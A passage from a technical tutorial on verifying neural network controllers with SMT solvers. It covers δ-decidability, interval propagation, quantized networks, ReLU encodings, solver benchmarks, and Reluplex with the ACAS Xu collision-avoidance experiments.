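*δ-Decidability over the Reals* (2012), a companion paper by Gao, Avigad and Clarke on formulas with quantifiers, shows that the general problem stays undecidable without either the theorem's bounds or its tolerance. With both, deciding queries with sine and exponential is NP-complete, like propositional satisfiability. Deciding queries that contain differential equations is PSPACE-complete, which is probably harder.

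An unsat answer proves the property without any tolerance, whereas delta-sat leaves it open. Gao and colleagues argue that delta-sat is still informative, because a system that becomes unsafe under a tiny perturbation can hardly count as safe. This is reasonable if the tolerance corresponds to something physical, such as sensor error. But the solver loosens every equation in the formula, including those that only name intermediate results. If one equation defines z and another multiplies z by 1,000, a tolerance of 0.001 in the first can shift the result by 1. Substituting the values from a delta-sat answer into the original formula, or rerunning the query with a smaller δ, can help show whether the violation is real. Neither helps much in stability proofs, where the inequality becomes an equality at the fixed point.

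### Interval constraint propagation

The grid in the proof would be far too large in practice. If f changes no faster than its input and δ = 0.001, four variables between 0 and 1 require about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ points. Solvers instead use interval constraint propagation, which discards whole regions at once.

Consider the plant x' = 1.5x + u again, now with a single tanh neuron as the controller, u = −tanh(2x). Can the next state reach 0.8 from a start between 0 and 1? The query is

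0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and 1.5x − tanh(2x) ≥ 0.8.

Since tanh(2x) is at least 0 on this interval, 1.5x must be at least 0.8, so x must be at least 0.53. For such x, tanh(2x) is at least 0.78, so 1.5x must be at least 1.58, which requires x > 1.05. No value in the interval satisfies this, so two rounds of pruning prove the query unsat.

If the threshold is 0.5 instead, pruning stalls at an interval from about 0.97 to 1. The solver then branches, splitting the interval and pruning each part separately. It continues until every part is empty, or returns delta-sat if it reaches a part narrower than a preset width. Here x = 1 gives a next state of 0.54, so the counterexample is genuine.

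Gao and colleagues prove that this branch-and-prune procedure is δ-complete for a suitable width exactly when the pruning step meets three requirements. It must never enlarge a region, never remove a solution, and keep a region only if interval arithmetic cannot rule out a solution there. Rounding does no harm as long as the solver rounds outwards, so that each computed interval contains the true one.

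The main weakness of interval arithmetic is that it bounds each term separately, even when terms share a variable. For x between 0 and 1, it puts the next state, 1.5x − tanh(2x), between −0.96 and 1.5, while the true range is about −0.09 to 0.54. Smaller intervals reduce the error, but halving the range of each of n variables produces 2ⁿ regions.

dReal, which Gao, Kong and Clarke (2013), in *dReal*, introduced as an open-source SMT solver, combines a SAT engine for the connectives with interval constraint propagation as the theory solver. The plant need not be in discrete steps either. *SAT Modulo ODEs*, by Gao, Kong and Clarke, extends the method to differential equations and reports benchmarks with several hundred nonlinear equations and variables. Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao (2018), in *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals*, added formulas that contain both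 "there is" and "for every", such as the search for a gain that works from every starting state.

iSAT3, from the University of Freiburg, has no separate theory solver. Its SAT engine makes decisions about interval bounds directly, for instance by choosing the lower half of a variable's range. Before the search begins, it breaks each constraint into steps with a single operation. Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues, in *Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, give the example h = x + y with h between 1 and 9, x between 1 and 3, and y between 4 and 10. The sum is at least 5, so h shrinks to the range from 5 to 9, and since y = h − x, y can be at most 8.

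Scheibler and colleagues applied iSAT3 to a neural network that balances a pole on a moving cart. Each 20-millisecond control step consisted of ten smaller numerical steps, and this decomposition turned it into more than 400 constraints, most of them about intermediate results. They therefore added operations that bound the output of the whole network, or of the whole plant, at once. This left the solver with five important variables per step and substantially reduced memory use and computing time.

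iSAT3 can also end with an inconclusive answer, called a candidate solution. This is a small region in which each constraint is consistent by itself, but in which the constraints need not have a common solution. dReal's delta-sat is stronger, because it guarantees that the weakened formula has a solution.

### What to do about a cosine

A cosine in the plant's equations limits the choice of solver. Cao and colleagues studied a plant with two state variables and the term cos x₁ in its equations. The safety proof requires an expression to be positive everywhere on the circle x₁² + x₂² = 1. Z3 and Yices do not support the cosine. dReal does, but it requires finite bounds on all variables, and the problem placed none on x₁ and x₂. That left cvc5, which reached the 30-second time limit without an answer. A language model then wrote a Lean proof that the expression is at least 0.3.

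The Lean proof uses only one fact about the cosine, namely that it is never below −1. An engineer could therefore replace cos x₁ with a new variable c, where −1 ≤ c ≤ 1, which turns the query into polynomial arithmetic that Z3 accepts. If Z3 returns unsat, the original query is unsat too, because c can take every value that cos x₁ can. A sat answer would not settle the original query, since c might not equal cos x₁.

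dReal is also an option, because every point of the circle has coordinates between −1 and 1, so adding these bounds loses nothing. With a margin of 0.3, a sufficiently small δ would leave the weakened query without a solution, and unsat would be the only permitted answer. How long either solver would need is a separate question.

### Bit-vectors and floating point

Real arithmetic treats every number as exact, while a controller runs on hardware with limited precision. Quantization stores a network's weights and intermediate values in few bits, often eight or fewer, to save memory and energy. Suppose the controller for x' = 1.5x + u is u = −0.6x. The closed loop is x' = 0.9x, so every state shrinks towards zero. If the hardware can store weights only as multiples of 0.25, then 0.6 is rounded to 0.5, the closed loop becomes x' = x, and the state stays constant.

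The theory of bit-vectors describes such arithmetic exactly. A bit-vector is a fixed-length sequence of zeros and ones, and the operations are those of a processor, including shifts and arithmetic with overflow. A bit-vector can take only finitely many values, so the theory is decidable. Solvers usually decide it with the bit-by-bit translation described in the previous section.

*Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) encodes each neuron in three steps. The first computes the weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The second divides the result by a power of two and rounds down, using a bit shift. The third limits the result to the range from 0 to 2ᴺ − 1, the largest value that fits in N bits. Rounding turns the two straight pieces of a ReLU into a staircase of many flat steps, so the linear methods that work well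 for exact ReLU networks become very inefficient.

They tested their method on an image classifier with 6-bit numbers, 784 inputs and layers of 64, 32 and 10 neurons. They checked whether changing each pixel by at most ε could alter the predicted digit. They used Boolector, a solver specialised in bit-vectors, because Z3, CVC4 and Yices had done much worse in earlier tests.

| Largest change per pixel | Solved with the earlier encoding | Solved with the improved encoding |
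|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.9% | 100% |
| 2 | 20.2% | 94.9% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 74.0% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 55.7% |

Most of the gain came from computing bounds for each neuron and removing activation-function branches that could never occur. Without this step, the method solved 22.5 percent of cases instead of 81.3 percent. The classifier has 106 neurons, compared with 192 in the racing-drone controller, and the property concerns a single decision. Few controllers have as many inputs as the classifier's 784, but a closed-loop query would contain a copy of the network for every time step.

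An engineer has to verify a network at the precision the hardware will use, because a result at one precision may not hold at another. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020) found in *How many bits does it take to quantize your neural network?* that a network can be robust against small input changes at one bit width but not at a larger one. A result for the exact real-valued network does not necessarily hold for its quantized versions either. The first version of the paper also measured how precision affected the behaviour of a neural controller for an inverted pendulum.

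Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying quantized networks against bit-vector specifications is PSPACE-hard, and concluded that quantization makes verification harder. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) shows that this conclusion depends on how the problem is stated. The hardness proof requires specifications that refer to individual bits, and it uses very wide numbers whose width can be written briefly (a width of 1,048,576 bits takes only 21 binary digits to write). If the network is already quantized, or if the specification consists of linear inequalities, the problem is NP-complete, as it is for exact ReLU networks. In theory, then, an 8-bit controller is no harder to verify than an exact one. It is still harder in practice, more likely because of the steps that rounding introduces than because of the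 complexity class.

Floating-point numbers, which most unquantized networks use, have their own theory. It covers rounding after every operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 equals 0 because rounding removes the 1. The theory is finite and decidable, but Henzinger and colleagues describe verification methods for it as extremely inefficient, so most researchers verify the real-valued network instead.

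### Integers, arrays and strings, and a choice of solver

Linear integer arithmetic suits gears, counters and timers, and is decidable. Integer arithmetic becomes undecidable once formulas may multiply variables together. The theory of arrays describes reading and writing at an index, which is useful for controllers stored as lookup tables and for the memory of control software. Theories of strings handle text, such as an operator's commands, and seldom matter for the control law.

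| System | Theory | Decidable? | Solvers to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU network with a linear plant | linear real arithmetic | yes | Z3, cvc5, Yices 2, MathSAT 5 |
| ReLU network or polynomial controller with a polynomial plant | nonlinear real arithmetic | yes, at up to doubly exponential cost | Z3, cvc5, Yices 2 |
| tanh or sigmoid network | real arithmetic with the exponential function | open in 2023; yes up to δ with bounded variables | dReal, iSAT3, cvc5 |
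| Any controller with sines or cosines in the plant | real arithmetic with sine | no; yes up to δ with bounded variables | dReal, iSAT3, cvc5 |
| Plant given by differential equations | real arithmetic with their solutions | not in general; yes up to δ with bounded variables | dReal |
| Quantized network | bit-vectors | yes | Boolector; also Z3, cvc5, Yices 2 |
| Network in floating-point arithmetic | floating point | yes, but slow | Z3, cvc5, MathSAT 5 |
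| Linear controller with gears or counters | linear arithmetic over integers and reals | yes | Z3, cvc5, Yices 2, MathSAT 5 |
| Lookup table with linear arithmetic | arrays and linear arithmetic | yes, without quantifiers | Z3, cvc5, Yices 2, MathSAT 5 |

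## Writing a neural network as a formula

A ReLU network consists of weighted sums and ReLUs, and linear real arithmetic can express both exactly. The engineer introduces a variable for every input and two for every neuron: z for the weighted sum that enters the activation, and h for the value that leaves it. Each weighted sum becomes an equation and each ReLU becomes an "or". For the two-neuron loop, take the question "can a state between 0 and 2 leave that range in one step?" The complete query is:

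| Part | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Allowed states | 0 ≤ x ≤ 2 |
| Weighted sums | z₁ = x and z₂ = x − 1 |
| First ReLU | (z₁ ≥ 0 and h₁ = z₁) or (z₁ < 0 and h₁ = 0) |
| Second ReLU | (z₂ ≥ 0 and h₂ = z₂) or (z₂ < 0 and h₂ = 0) |
| Action | u = −h₁ + h₂ |
| Plant | x' = 1.5x + u |
| Negated property | x' < 0 or x' > 2 |

A solution must satisfy every line. Without the plant, this is the standard encoding of a one-decision property, and *MUC-G4* still uses it in its 2025 work on compressed networks. In SMT-LIB an if-then-else makes it shorter, since (ite c a b) equals a when c is true and b otherwise. Here y stands for x':

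```
(set-logic QF_LRA)
(declare-const x Real)
(declare-const h1 Real)
(declare-const h2 Real)
(declare-const u Real)
(declare-const y Real)
(assert (and (>= x 0.0) (<= x 2.0)))
(assert (= h1 (ite (>= x 0.0) x 0.0)))
(assert (= h2 (ite (>= x 1.0) (- x 1.0) 0.0)))
(assert (= u (- h2 h1)))
(assert (= y (+ (* 1.5 x) u)))
(assert (or (< y 0.0) (> y 2.0)))
(check-sat)
```

Albarghouthi shows that the solutions of such a formula are exactly the computations the network can perform. The formula is practical to write down because its length grows only in proportion to the number of neurons and connections.

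One query can also contain two networks. Suppose an engineer wants to replace a controller with a smaller one. Both networks receive the same state x, and the solver searches for an x where their actions u₁ and u₂ differ by more than, say, 0.1, so that u₁ − u₂ > 0.1 or u₂ − u₁ > 0.1. Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, call this an equivalence property. It is harder to check than a property of one network because the solver must handle the ReLUs of both networks.

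### Counting the cases

Each ReLU in the running example is either active or inactive, which gives four combinations:

| First neuron | Second neuron | States | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | 1 ≤ x ≤ 2 | 1.5x − 1, between 0.5 and 2 |
| active | inactive | 0 ≤ x < 1 | 0.5x, between 0 and 0.5 |
| inactive | active | none, since x < 0 contradicts x ≥ 1 | – |
| inactive | inactive | none, since x < 0 is not allowed | – |

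The next state never leaves the range, so the query is unsat. The same argument applies to each later state, so a run that starts between 0 and 2 stays there forever.

If 3 replaces 2 in both the allowed states and the property, the query is sat. When both neurons are active, the next state is still 1.5x − 1, which exceeds 3 whenever x is above 8/3, and x can now be as large as 3. The solver might return x = 3, with h₁ = 3, h₂ = 2, u = −1 and a next state of 3.5.

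*SMT and MILP Solvers for Verification*, an online guide, uses "activation pattern" to mean a labeling of every neuron as active or inactive. Each additional neuron doubles the number of patterns, so n neurons have 2ⁿ. Ten neurons have 1,024 patterns, and the 192 neurons of the racing-drone controller have about 6 × 10⁵⁷. Many patterns are impossible, like the one in the third row of the table, but the solver has to determine which. Because the problem is NP-complete, no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

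### Fixing neurons in advance

Simple bounds can eliminate many patterns before the search begins. The engineer computes limits on each weighted sum from the limits on the inputs, using the most extreme value of every term. If x is between 0 and 2, then z₁ is between 0 and 2, and z₂ is between −1 and 1. The first neuron therefore always passes its input on, so the engineer can replace its "or" with h₁ = z₁, and only the second neuron still needs a case split. If the allowed states range only from 1.2 to 2, z₂ is at least 0.2, so the second neuron also always passes its input on and the query has no ReLU cases.

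If the bounds leave k neurons open, at most 2ᵏ patterns remain. The same step produced most of Henzinger and colleagues' improvement on quantized networks. It works best for small regions of states and for neurons near the input, since the bounds usually loosen from layer to layer. For example, bounds of 0 to 2 on h₁ and 0 to 1 on h₂ give an action between −2 and 1, although the true range is −1 to 0.

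### Discrete actions

Some controllers choose from a short list of actions. The network computes a score for each, and the controller takes the action with the highest score, an operation known as argmax. Comparisons are enough to encode it. Let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be a car's scores for braking, coasting and accelerating. To prove that the car never accelerates when the gap is below 10 metres, the engineer asks for a state with

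gap < 10 and s₃ ≥ s₁ and s₃ ≥ s₂.

To prove that the controller always brakes there, the last two conditions become "s₂ ≥ s₁ or s₃ ≥ s₁". Both queries count a tie as a violation, which is the cautious choice if the engineer does not know how the software breaks ties. Many networks also convert scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which the query can leave out because it does not change which score is highest.

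A closed-loop query must also encode what each action does, so it needs an "or" with one alternative per action, such as "s₁ ≥ s₂ and s₁ ≥ s₃ and u = −1" for braking. Limits on a continuous action also need an "or". If the motor clips torque to its range, the formula has one case for torque below the range, one for torque inside it and one for torque above it.

### Sigmoid and tanh

Linear arithmetic can enclose the curve of a smooth activation in boxes, but it cannot express the curve exactly. Sigmoid and tanh always increase, so between two inputs the output lies between the values at those inputs. Albarghouthi encloses the sigmoid in four boxes, one of which allows any output between 0.5 and 0.73 when the input is between 0 and 1.

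The tanh controller from the previous section, u = −tanh(2x), needs only two boxes for one of its queries. The question was whether the next state, 1.5x − tanh(2x), can reach 0.8 from a start between 0 and 1. Let t stand for tanh(2x):

- if 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.5, then 0 ≤ t ≤ 0.77;
- if 0.5 < x ≤ 1, then 0.76 ≤ t ≤ 0.97.

In the lower half the next state is at most 0.75, and in the upper half it is at most 1.5 − 0.76 = 0.74. The query is unsat, which proves the property for the real tanh because the boxes contain the whole curve. With a threshold of 0.6, the solver could return x = 0.5 and t = 0, which is a false alarm because the true value of t at that point is tanh(1), or 0.76. More and smaller boxes would remove the false alarm but give the solver more cases to check.

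Solvers that support the exponential function can also take the definition of tanh directly. If the solver uses intervals, the way the definition is written affects how tight the bounds are. For v between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic on (eᵛ − e⁻ᵛ)/(eᵛ + e⁻ᵛ) gives an upper bound of 1.72, because v occurs four times. The equivalent expression 1 − 2/(e²ᵛ + 1) contains v once and gives 0.77, almost exactly the true maximum. *Verification of Sigmoidal Artificial Neural Networks using iSAT* (Grundt, Jurj and colleagues, 2022) adds the sigmoid to the solver as a built-in operation and compares this with assembling it from basic operations.

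### The first attempts

*An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (Pulina and Tacchella, 2010) contains what Albarghouthi believes to be the first encoding of neural networks as constraints for verification. The network had three hidden sigmoid neurons and predicted one coordinate of a robot arm's tip from the arm's six joint angles, but it was not a controller. In the training data this coordinate always lay within 0.35 metres of zero, and Pulina and Tacchella wanted to prove that the network's predictions always would too.

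They enclosed the sigmoid in boxes of width p and gave the formula to the solver HySAT. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so it rises by at most p/4 across each box. If HySAT found a violation, their program ran the real network on that input. If the violation was a false alarm, the program divided p by 1.1 and repeated the query.

The network violated the 0.35-metre limit, and even one of 0.55 metres, although its typical error on unseen data was only 0.024 metres. A limit of 0.575 metres was provable in about six seconds. Adding false alarms to the training data and retraining the network lowered the provable limit to 0.45 metres, but retraining sometimes made a previously proved limit unprovable.

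Greater precision sharply increased solving time, even for three neurons. For a limit of 0.65 metres, HySAT took 0.13 seconds with p = 0.5, 30 seconds with p = 0.05, and about 27 hours with p = 0.005. Pulina and Tacchella extended the work in 2012, but in a paper with Leofante and others, they write that these early methods handled only tens of activation functions.

### Four solvers on electric-motor networks

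*Leveraging Satisfiability Modulo Theory Solvers for Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) directly compares modern solvers on 15 networks trained on 185 hours of recordings from an electric motor. Each network estimates the motor's torque and two temperatures from nine measurements, such as voltages and speed. The networks come in five sizes, from 16 to 64 hidden neurons, with one network for each of the ReLU, sigmoid and tanh activations at every size.

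The property was robustness, meaning that if every input changes by at most ε, every output must change by less than δ. Three values of ε and two of δ gave six queries per network. MathSAT, cvc5, Z3 and Yices 2 ran with default settings and a limit of one hour per query.

Of the 30 ReLU queries, MathSAT and cvc5 each solved 29, and Z3 and Yices 2 each solved 26. All 15 queries with δ = 0.1 had counterexamples, and every solved query with δ = 1 ended in a proof. The table gives the solving times in seconds for δ = 1 and the largest input change, ε = 0.1. A dash means that the solver ran out of time.

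| Hidden neurons | MathSAT | cvc5 | Z3 | Yices 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4.6 | 7.6 | – | 7.6 |
| 16 + 8 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 1.1 | 4.7 |
| 32 | 183 | 254 | – | – |
| 32 + 16 | – | – | – | – |
| 64 | 2,891 | 2,923 | – | – |

Z3 and Yices 2, however, found each of the 15 counterexamples in less than 0.2 seconds, whereas MathSAT took up to nine minutes. It therefore makes sense to run several solvers on the same query and stop at the first answer.

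The size of the input region mattered as much as the network. With ε = 0.001, Z3 completed all five proofs in under a second each, probably because most neurons stay on one side of zero across such a small region. The effect of the network's shape is less clear. Kuper, Katz and colleagues observed in *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) that many narrow layers are generally easier to verify than a few wide ones. The motor results only partly agree, since 16 + 8 neurons were easier to verify than 32, but 32 + 16 were harder than 64.

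The results were much worse for sigmoid and tanh. Z3 and Yices 2 did not support the exponential function, and cvc5 solved none of the 60 queries. MathSAT solved seven, all for sigmoid networks. The researchers wrote tanh(v) as (e^v − e^(−v)) / (e^v + e^(−v)), and the four occurrences of v may have made those queries harder than necessary.

These figures are more informative about the solvers than about the motor. The researchers scaled the data to between 0 and 1, or between −1 and 1, so an output change of 1 is at least half the range, and proving that such a change cannot happen is a weak guarantee. All four solvers have also changed since 2023.

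In *Can We Formally Verify Neural PDE Surrogates?*, Baheri and Laguna Peralta (2026) encoded ten networks that predict how a substance spreads and decays, each with 85 to 117 parameters, and used Z3 to check whether the predicted concentration could become negative. For the six networks without ReLUs, Z3 settled every query, with two proofs and four counterexamples. For the four with ReLUs, it found one counterexample and ran out of time on the rest. A simple search that followed the slope of the output found violations in all four. A timeout is therefore no evidence that a property holds, and such a search is worth trying before running a solver.

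*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports an even lower success rate for ESBMC, a program checker that relies on SMT solvers. ESBMC solved 16 of 96 queries about ReLU networks built from propositional formulas, none with more than eight variables. These networks are an unusually severe test, though, and trained controllers may well be easier to verify.

### Blind case splitting

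Most of the difficulty comes from how a general solver treats a ReLU. Until the SAT engine chooses a side of the "or", the theory solver has no constraint on that neuron's output. Suppose the engine has made the first neuron of the running example active but has not yet decided the second. The theory solver then has the constraint x' = 0.5x + h₂, but h₂ could be 100, so the next state could exceed 2 for any x. The solver can find the contradiction only after the engine decides the second neuron.

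With n neurons in a single hidden layer, all connected to the output, one undecided neuron is enough to make any output seem possible. A conflict with the output limit therefore involves every neuron, and the clause that the solver learns from it excludes just one activation pattern. Conflicts between the neurons' inputs, such as x < 0 with x ≥ 1, can still give short clauses, but clause learning becomes much less effective, and the solver may have to check up to 2^n patterns one by one. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which also compares Z3 and other solvers with a specialised one, reports that this exponential growth occurs in practice.

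Bounds help even when they do not determine which side of a neuron's "or" holds. Since z₂ lies between −1 and 1, the engineer can add 0 ≤ h₂ ≤ 1, which is true in both cases. The next state, 0.5x + h₂, is then between 0 and 2, and the theory solver can prove the query unsat without splitting.

### Exact fractions

The other cause is the time each case takes. The exact fractions that SMT solvers use can become very long. Dividing a weight of 0.37 by one of 0.59 gives 37/59, and adding 0.41 gives 6119/5900. Real weights have more digits, and a large network can require millions of such steps. According to Katz and colleagues, exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower than floating point.

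This problem is rare in program verification, which these solvers were mainly developed for. *On using floating-point computations to help an exact linear arithmetic decision procedure* (2009) explains that program verification constraints typically involve few variables and small coefficients, and that Z3 and Yices handle them well. But a weighted sum in a neural network usually involves every neuron of the previous layer. Case splitting is the more serious obstacle, because slow arithmetic multiplies the time each case takes, while every undecided neuron can double the number of cases. The networks without ReLUs that Baheri and Laguna Peralta tested also had dense matrices, yet Z3 completed both of its proofs for them in under three seconds.

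A solver can do less exact arithmetic by searching in floating point and checking only the result exactly. *A Survey of Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2016) describes a version that keeps only the list of variables the simplex method had solved for at the end of the floating-point run. That list determines the final equations, which the solver recomputes with fractions. If they confirm the contradiction, the unsat result is as reliable as one from an entirely exact search.

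## Solvers built for ReLU networks

A general SMT solver receives each ReLU as an "or" of two cases and has no constraint on the neuron's output until it picks one. Reluplex (from "ReLU" and "simplex"), which Katz and colleagues presented in 2017, removes the "or" from the formula. It lets a ReLU have inconsistent values temporarily, then repairs them, and splits into cases only if repeated repairs fail.

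### ReLU as part of the theory

Katz and colleagues extend linear real arithmetic with one predicate, ReLU(z, h), which is true exactly when h = max(0, z). Each neuron has the same two variables as in the previous section. The weighted sum z is called backward-facing because it connects the neuron to the previous layer, and the output h is called forward-facing because the next layer uses it. A whole network is then a list of equations and ReLU constraints joined by "and", so the SAT engine has no cases to work through at the start, and the theory solver receives the constraints for every neuron at once.

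The theory solver extends simplex, which repairs violated bounds one at a time. Simplex stores its equations in a tableau, where each equation expresses one variable, called basic, in terms of others, called nonbasic. The algorithm can change a nonbasic variable directly and then recompute the basic ones, so the equations always hold, though variables may temporarily violate their bounds. When a basic variable is out of bounds, the algorithm pivots. It solves that variable's equation for one of the nonbasic variables, swapping their roles, and then moves the out-of-bounds variable back to its bound. If no nonbasic variable can move in the direction needed, the constraints have no solution.

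Reluplex tolerates broken pairs, in which h differs from max(0, z), in the same way that simplex tolerates violated bounds. It adds these rules:

- If z is nonbasic and h is not negative, set z to the value of h.
- If h is nonbasic, set h to max(0, z).
- If the variable to be changed is basic, pivot first to make it nonbasic.
- If the bounds of z allow both signs, the solver may split, adding z ≤ 0 in one branch and z ≥ 0 in the other.

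The solver returns sat once every variable is within its bounds and every pair is consistent. Katz and colleagues have it repair violated bounds before inconsistent pairs, but repairing a pair often pushes another variable out of bounds.

### A query solved without a split

Katz and colleagues trace the procedure on a network with one input x, two hidden neurons and one output y:

z₁ = x, z₂ = −x, y = h₁ + h₂.

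These equations make y the absolute value of x. The query asks for an input between 0 and 1 whose output is between 0.5 and 1, and any x from 0.5 to 1 is a solution. To build the tableau, the solver introduces a variable for each equation:

a₁ = −x + z₁, a₂ = x + z₂, a₃ = −h₁ − h₂ + y.

The lower and upper bounds of a₁, a₂ and a₃ are all 0, so the original equations hold in any solution. Every variable starts at 0.

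| Operation | x | z₁ | h₁ | z₂ | h₂ | y | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Set y to 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a₃ = 0.5 |
| Pivot a₃ with h₁, set a₃ to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | h₁ differs from max(0, z₁) |
| Set z₁ to the value of h₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a₁ = 0.5 |
| Pivot a₁ with x, set a₁ to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a₂ = 0.5 |
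| Pivot a₂ with z₂, set a₂ to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

The solver has propagated the requirement that the output be at least 0.5 back through the network to the input without having to decide whether either neuron was active.

The choice of pivot was also a little lucky. If the solver had pivoted a₃ with h₂ instead, it would have set z₂ to 0.5, which requires x = −0.5. Since x cannot be negative, the solver would then have had to move z₂ back to 0, breaking the pair again.

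### When repairs fail

Such loops are unavoidable when a query has no solution. In the same network with x between −1 and 1, y cannot reach 1.5, because the absolute value of x is at most 1. A solver searching for y = 1.5 can satisfy y = h₁ + h₂ with h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0.5, for example, but h₁ = 1 requires x = 1, while h₂ = 0.5 requires x = −0.5, so every repair violates another constraint.

Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each pair and splits on a pair when its count reaches five, a threshold that Katz and colleagues found by experiment. This lazy splitting confines the case analysis to the neurons that cause trouble. In the example, one split is enough:

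- If z₁ ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0, so y = h₂, which is at most 1.
- If z₁ ≥ 0, then x ≥ 0, so z₂ ≤ 0 and h₂ = 0. That leaves y = h₁, which is again at most 1.

Both branches contradict y ≥ 1.5, so the query is unsat. In the branch with z₁ ≥ 0, the solver derived the second neuron's state from its bounds, so it did not need to split on that neuron.

The previous section described this bound tightening as preparation for the solver. Reluplex repeats it throughout the search, starting from the new bounds that each split supplies. Simplex programs usually tighten bounds sparingly because it takes time. For ReLU networks the time is well spent, since each neuron that the solver fixes can halve the number of remaining cases. In their aircraft experiments, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10 percent of the ReLUs fixed all the others.

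A branch ends when some variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound. Reluplex then backjumps like an ordinary SMT solver. For example, if the fifth of eight nested splits caused the contradiction, Reluplex undoes the eighth, seventh and sixth together.

Katz and colleagues prove that Reluplex is sound and complete, but the worst case is still exponential. Their proof that the problem is NP-complete shows why, by building networks that contain logic puzzles. If p, q and r are each 0 or 1, then

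1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r)

is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. This one neuron computes the clause "p or q or r", and 1 − p stands for "not p". A network can add up the values of n such clauses, and the query asks whether the total can be n. A few extra ReLUs keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. The query has a solution exactly when the propositional formula has one, so an algorithm that was fast on every ReLU network would also be fast on every propositional formula.

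The proof of soundness assumes exact arithmetic, but the program uses floating-point numbers for speed. After every 5,000 pivots, it checks the current values against the original equations. If the accumulated error exceeds 0.000001, it rebuilds the tableau from those equations. In most experiments, it did so at most twice. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this makes a wrong verdict less likely but does not rule it out.

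### Aircraft collision avoidance

The main test in the Reluplex paper was an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises whether and how to turn when another aircraft comes near. Its developers originally stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about whether certified aircraft hardware had enough memory. They then trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes.

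Seven quantities describe an encounter. Five are inputs to the network: the distance to the intruder, the direction to it, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The other two, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, determine which of the 45 networks to use. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers and gives a score to each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3 degrees per second.

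Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with general solvers on eight simple queries about two of the networks. For each query, a solver had up to four hours to determine whether a particular output could reach a given value. All eight queries had solutions.

| Solver | Queries solved | Time per solved query |
|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | 0 of 8 | – |
| Z3 | 0 of 8 | – |
| Yices | 2 of 8 | 1 and 37 seconds |
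| MathSAT | 2 of 8 | 2,040 and 9,780 seconds |
| Gurobi (integer programming) | 3 of 8 | 1 second |
| Reluplex | 8 of 8 | 2 to 93 seconds |

Gurobi quickly solved every query on which it needed no case splits and timed out on the rest. This supports the view that splitting, more than arithmetic, is the main obstacle. But all eight queries were satisfiable, so the comparison measures how quickly the solvers find solutions and does not directly measure how well they prove that none exist.

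The proofs came in the main experiment, with ten properties that aviation engineers might want.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for clear of conflict stays below a fixed limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timeouts | 394,517 for the proofs |
| 2. In similar conditions, clear of conflict never has the worst score | 36 | 35 violated, 1 proved | 82,419 for the violations, 463 for the proof |
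| 3. With the intruder directly ahead, the advisory is never clear of conflict | 42 | all proved | 28,156 |
| 4. The same, for another set of encounters with the intruder ahead | 42 | all proved | 12,475 |
| 5. If the intruder is near and approaches from the left, the advisory is strong right | 1 | proved | 19,355 |
| 7. With large vertical separation, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | timeout | – |
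| 8. With large vertical separation and weak left as the previous advisory, the next is weak left or clear of conflict | 1 | violated | 40,102 |
| 6, 9 and 10. Consistent advice in three further regions | 1 each | all proved | 180,288, 99,634 and 19,944 |

The 41 proofs of property 1 took four and a half days in total, or about 2 hours 40 minutes per network. Each needed roughly 37,000 splits, while 300 ReLUs allow 2 × 10⁹⁰ activation patterns. In the runs that finished, the maximum depth of nested splits, averaged over the networks tested for each property, ranged from 21 to 69. This is well below the number of ReLUs, so Reluplex handled many neurons through repairs and bounds, without splitting on them.

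The violations of property 2 came from a problem with the property. The networks strongly tend to repeat the previous advisory, so after a turn advisory they can give "clear of conflict" the worst score even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was later judged acceptable. The counterexample to property 8 showed a real defect, since the network disagreed with the lookup table there. Simulations had already revealed the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

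A further experiment tested whether one network's advisory stayed the same around each of five inputs when every input value could change by at most δ. For three of the five inputs, the advisory was robust for every δ up to 0.1, the largest value tested. For one of the others, Reluplex found a change of advisory at δ = 0.05 but proved that there was none at 0.025. Proofs took much longer as δ grew. For one input, the time rose from 6 seconds at δ = 0.01 to about four hours at δ = 0.1. Katz and colleagues also tried to prove robustness for all inputs at once, by comparing two copies of a network with slightly different inputs, but succeeded only for small networks.

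### Safe advice and a safe flight

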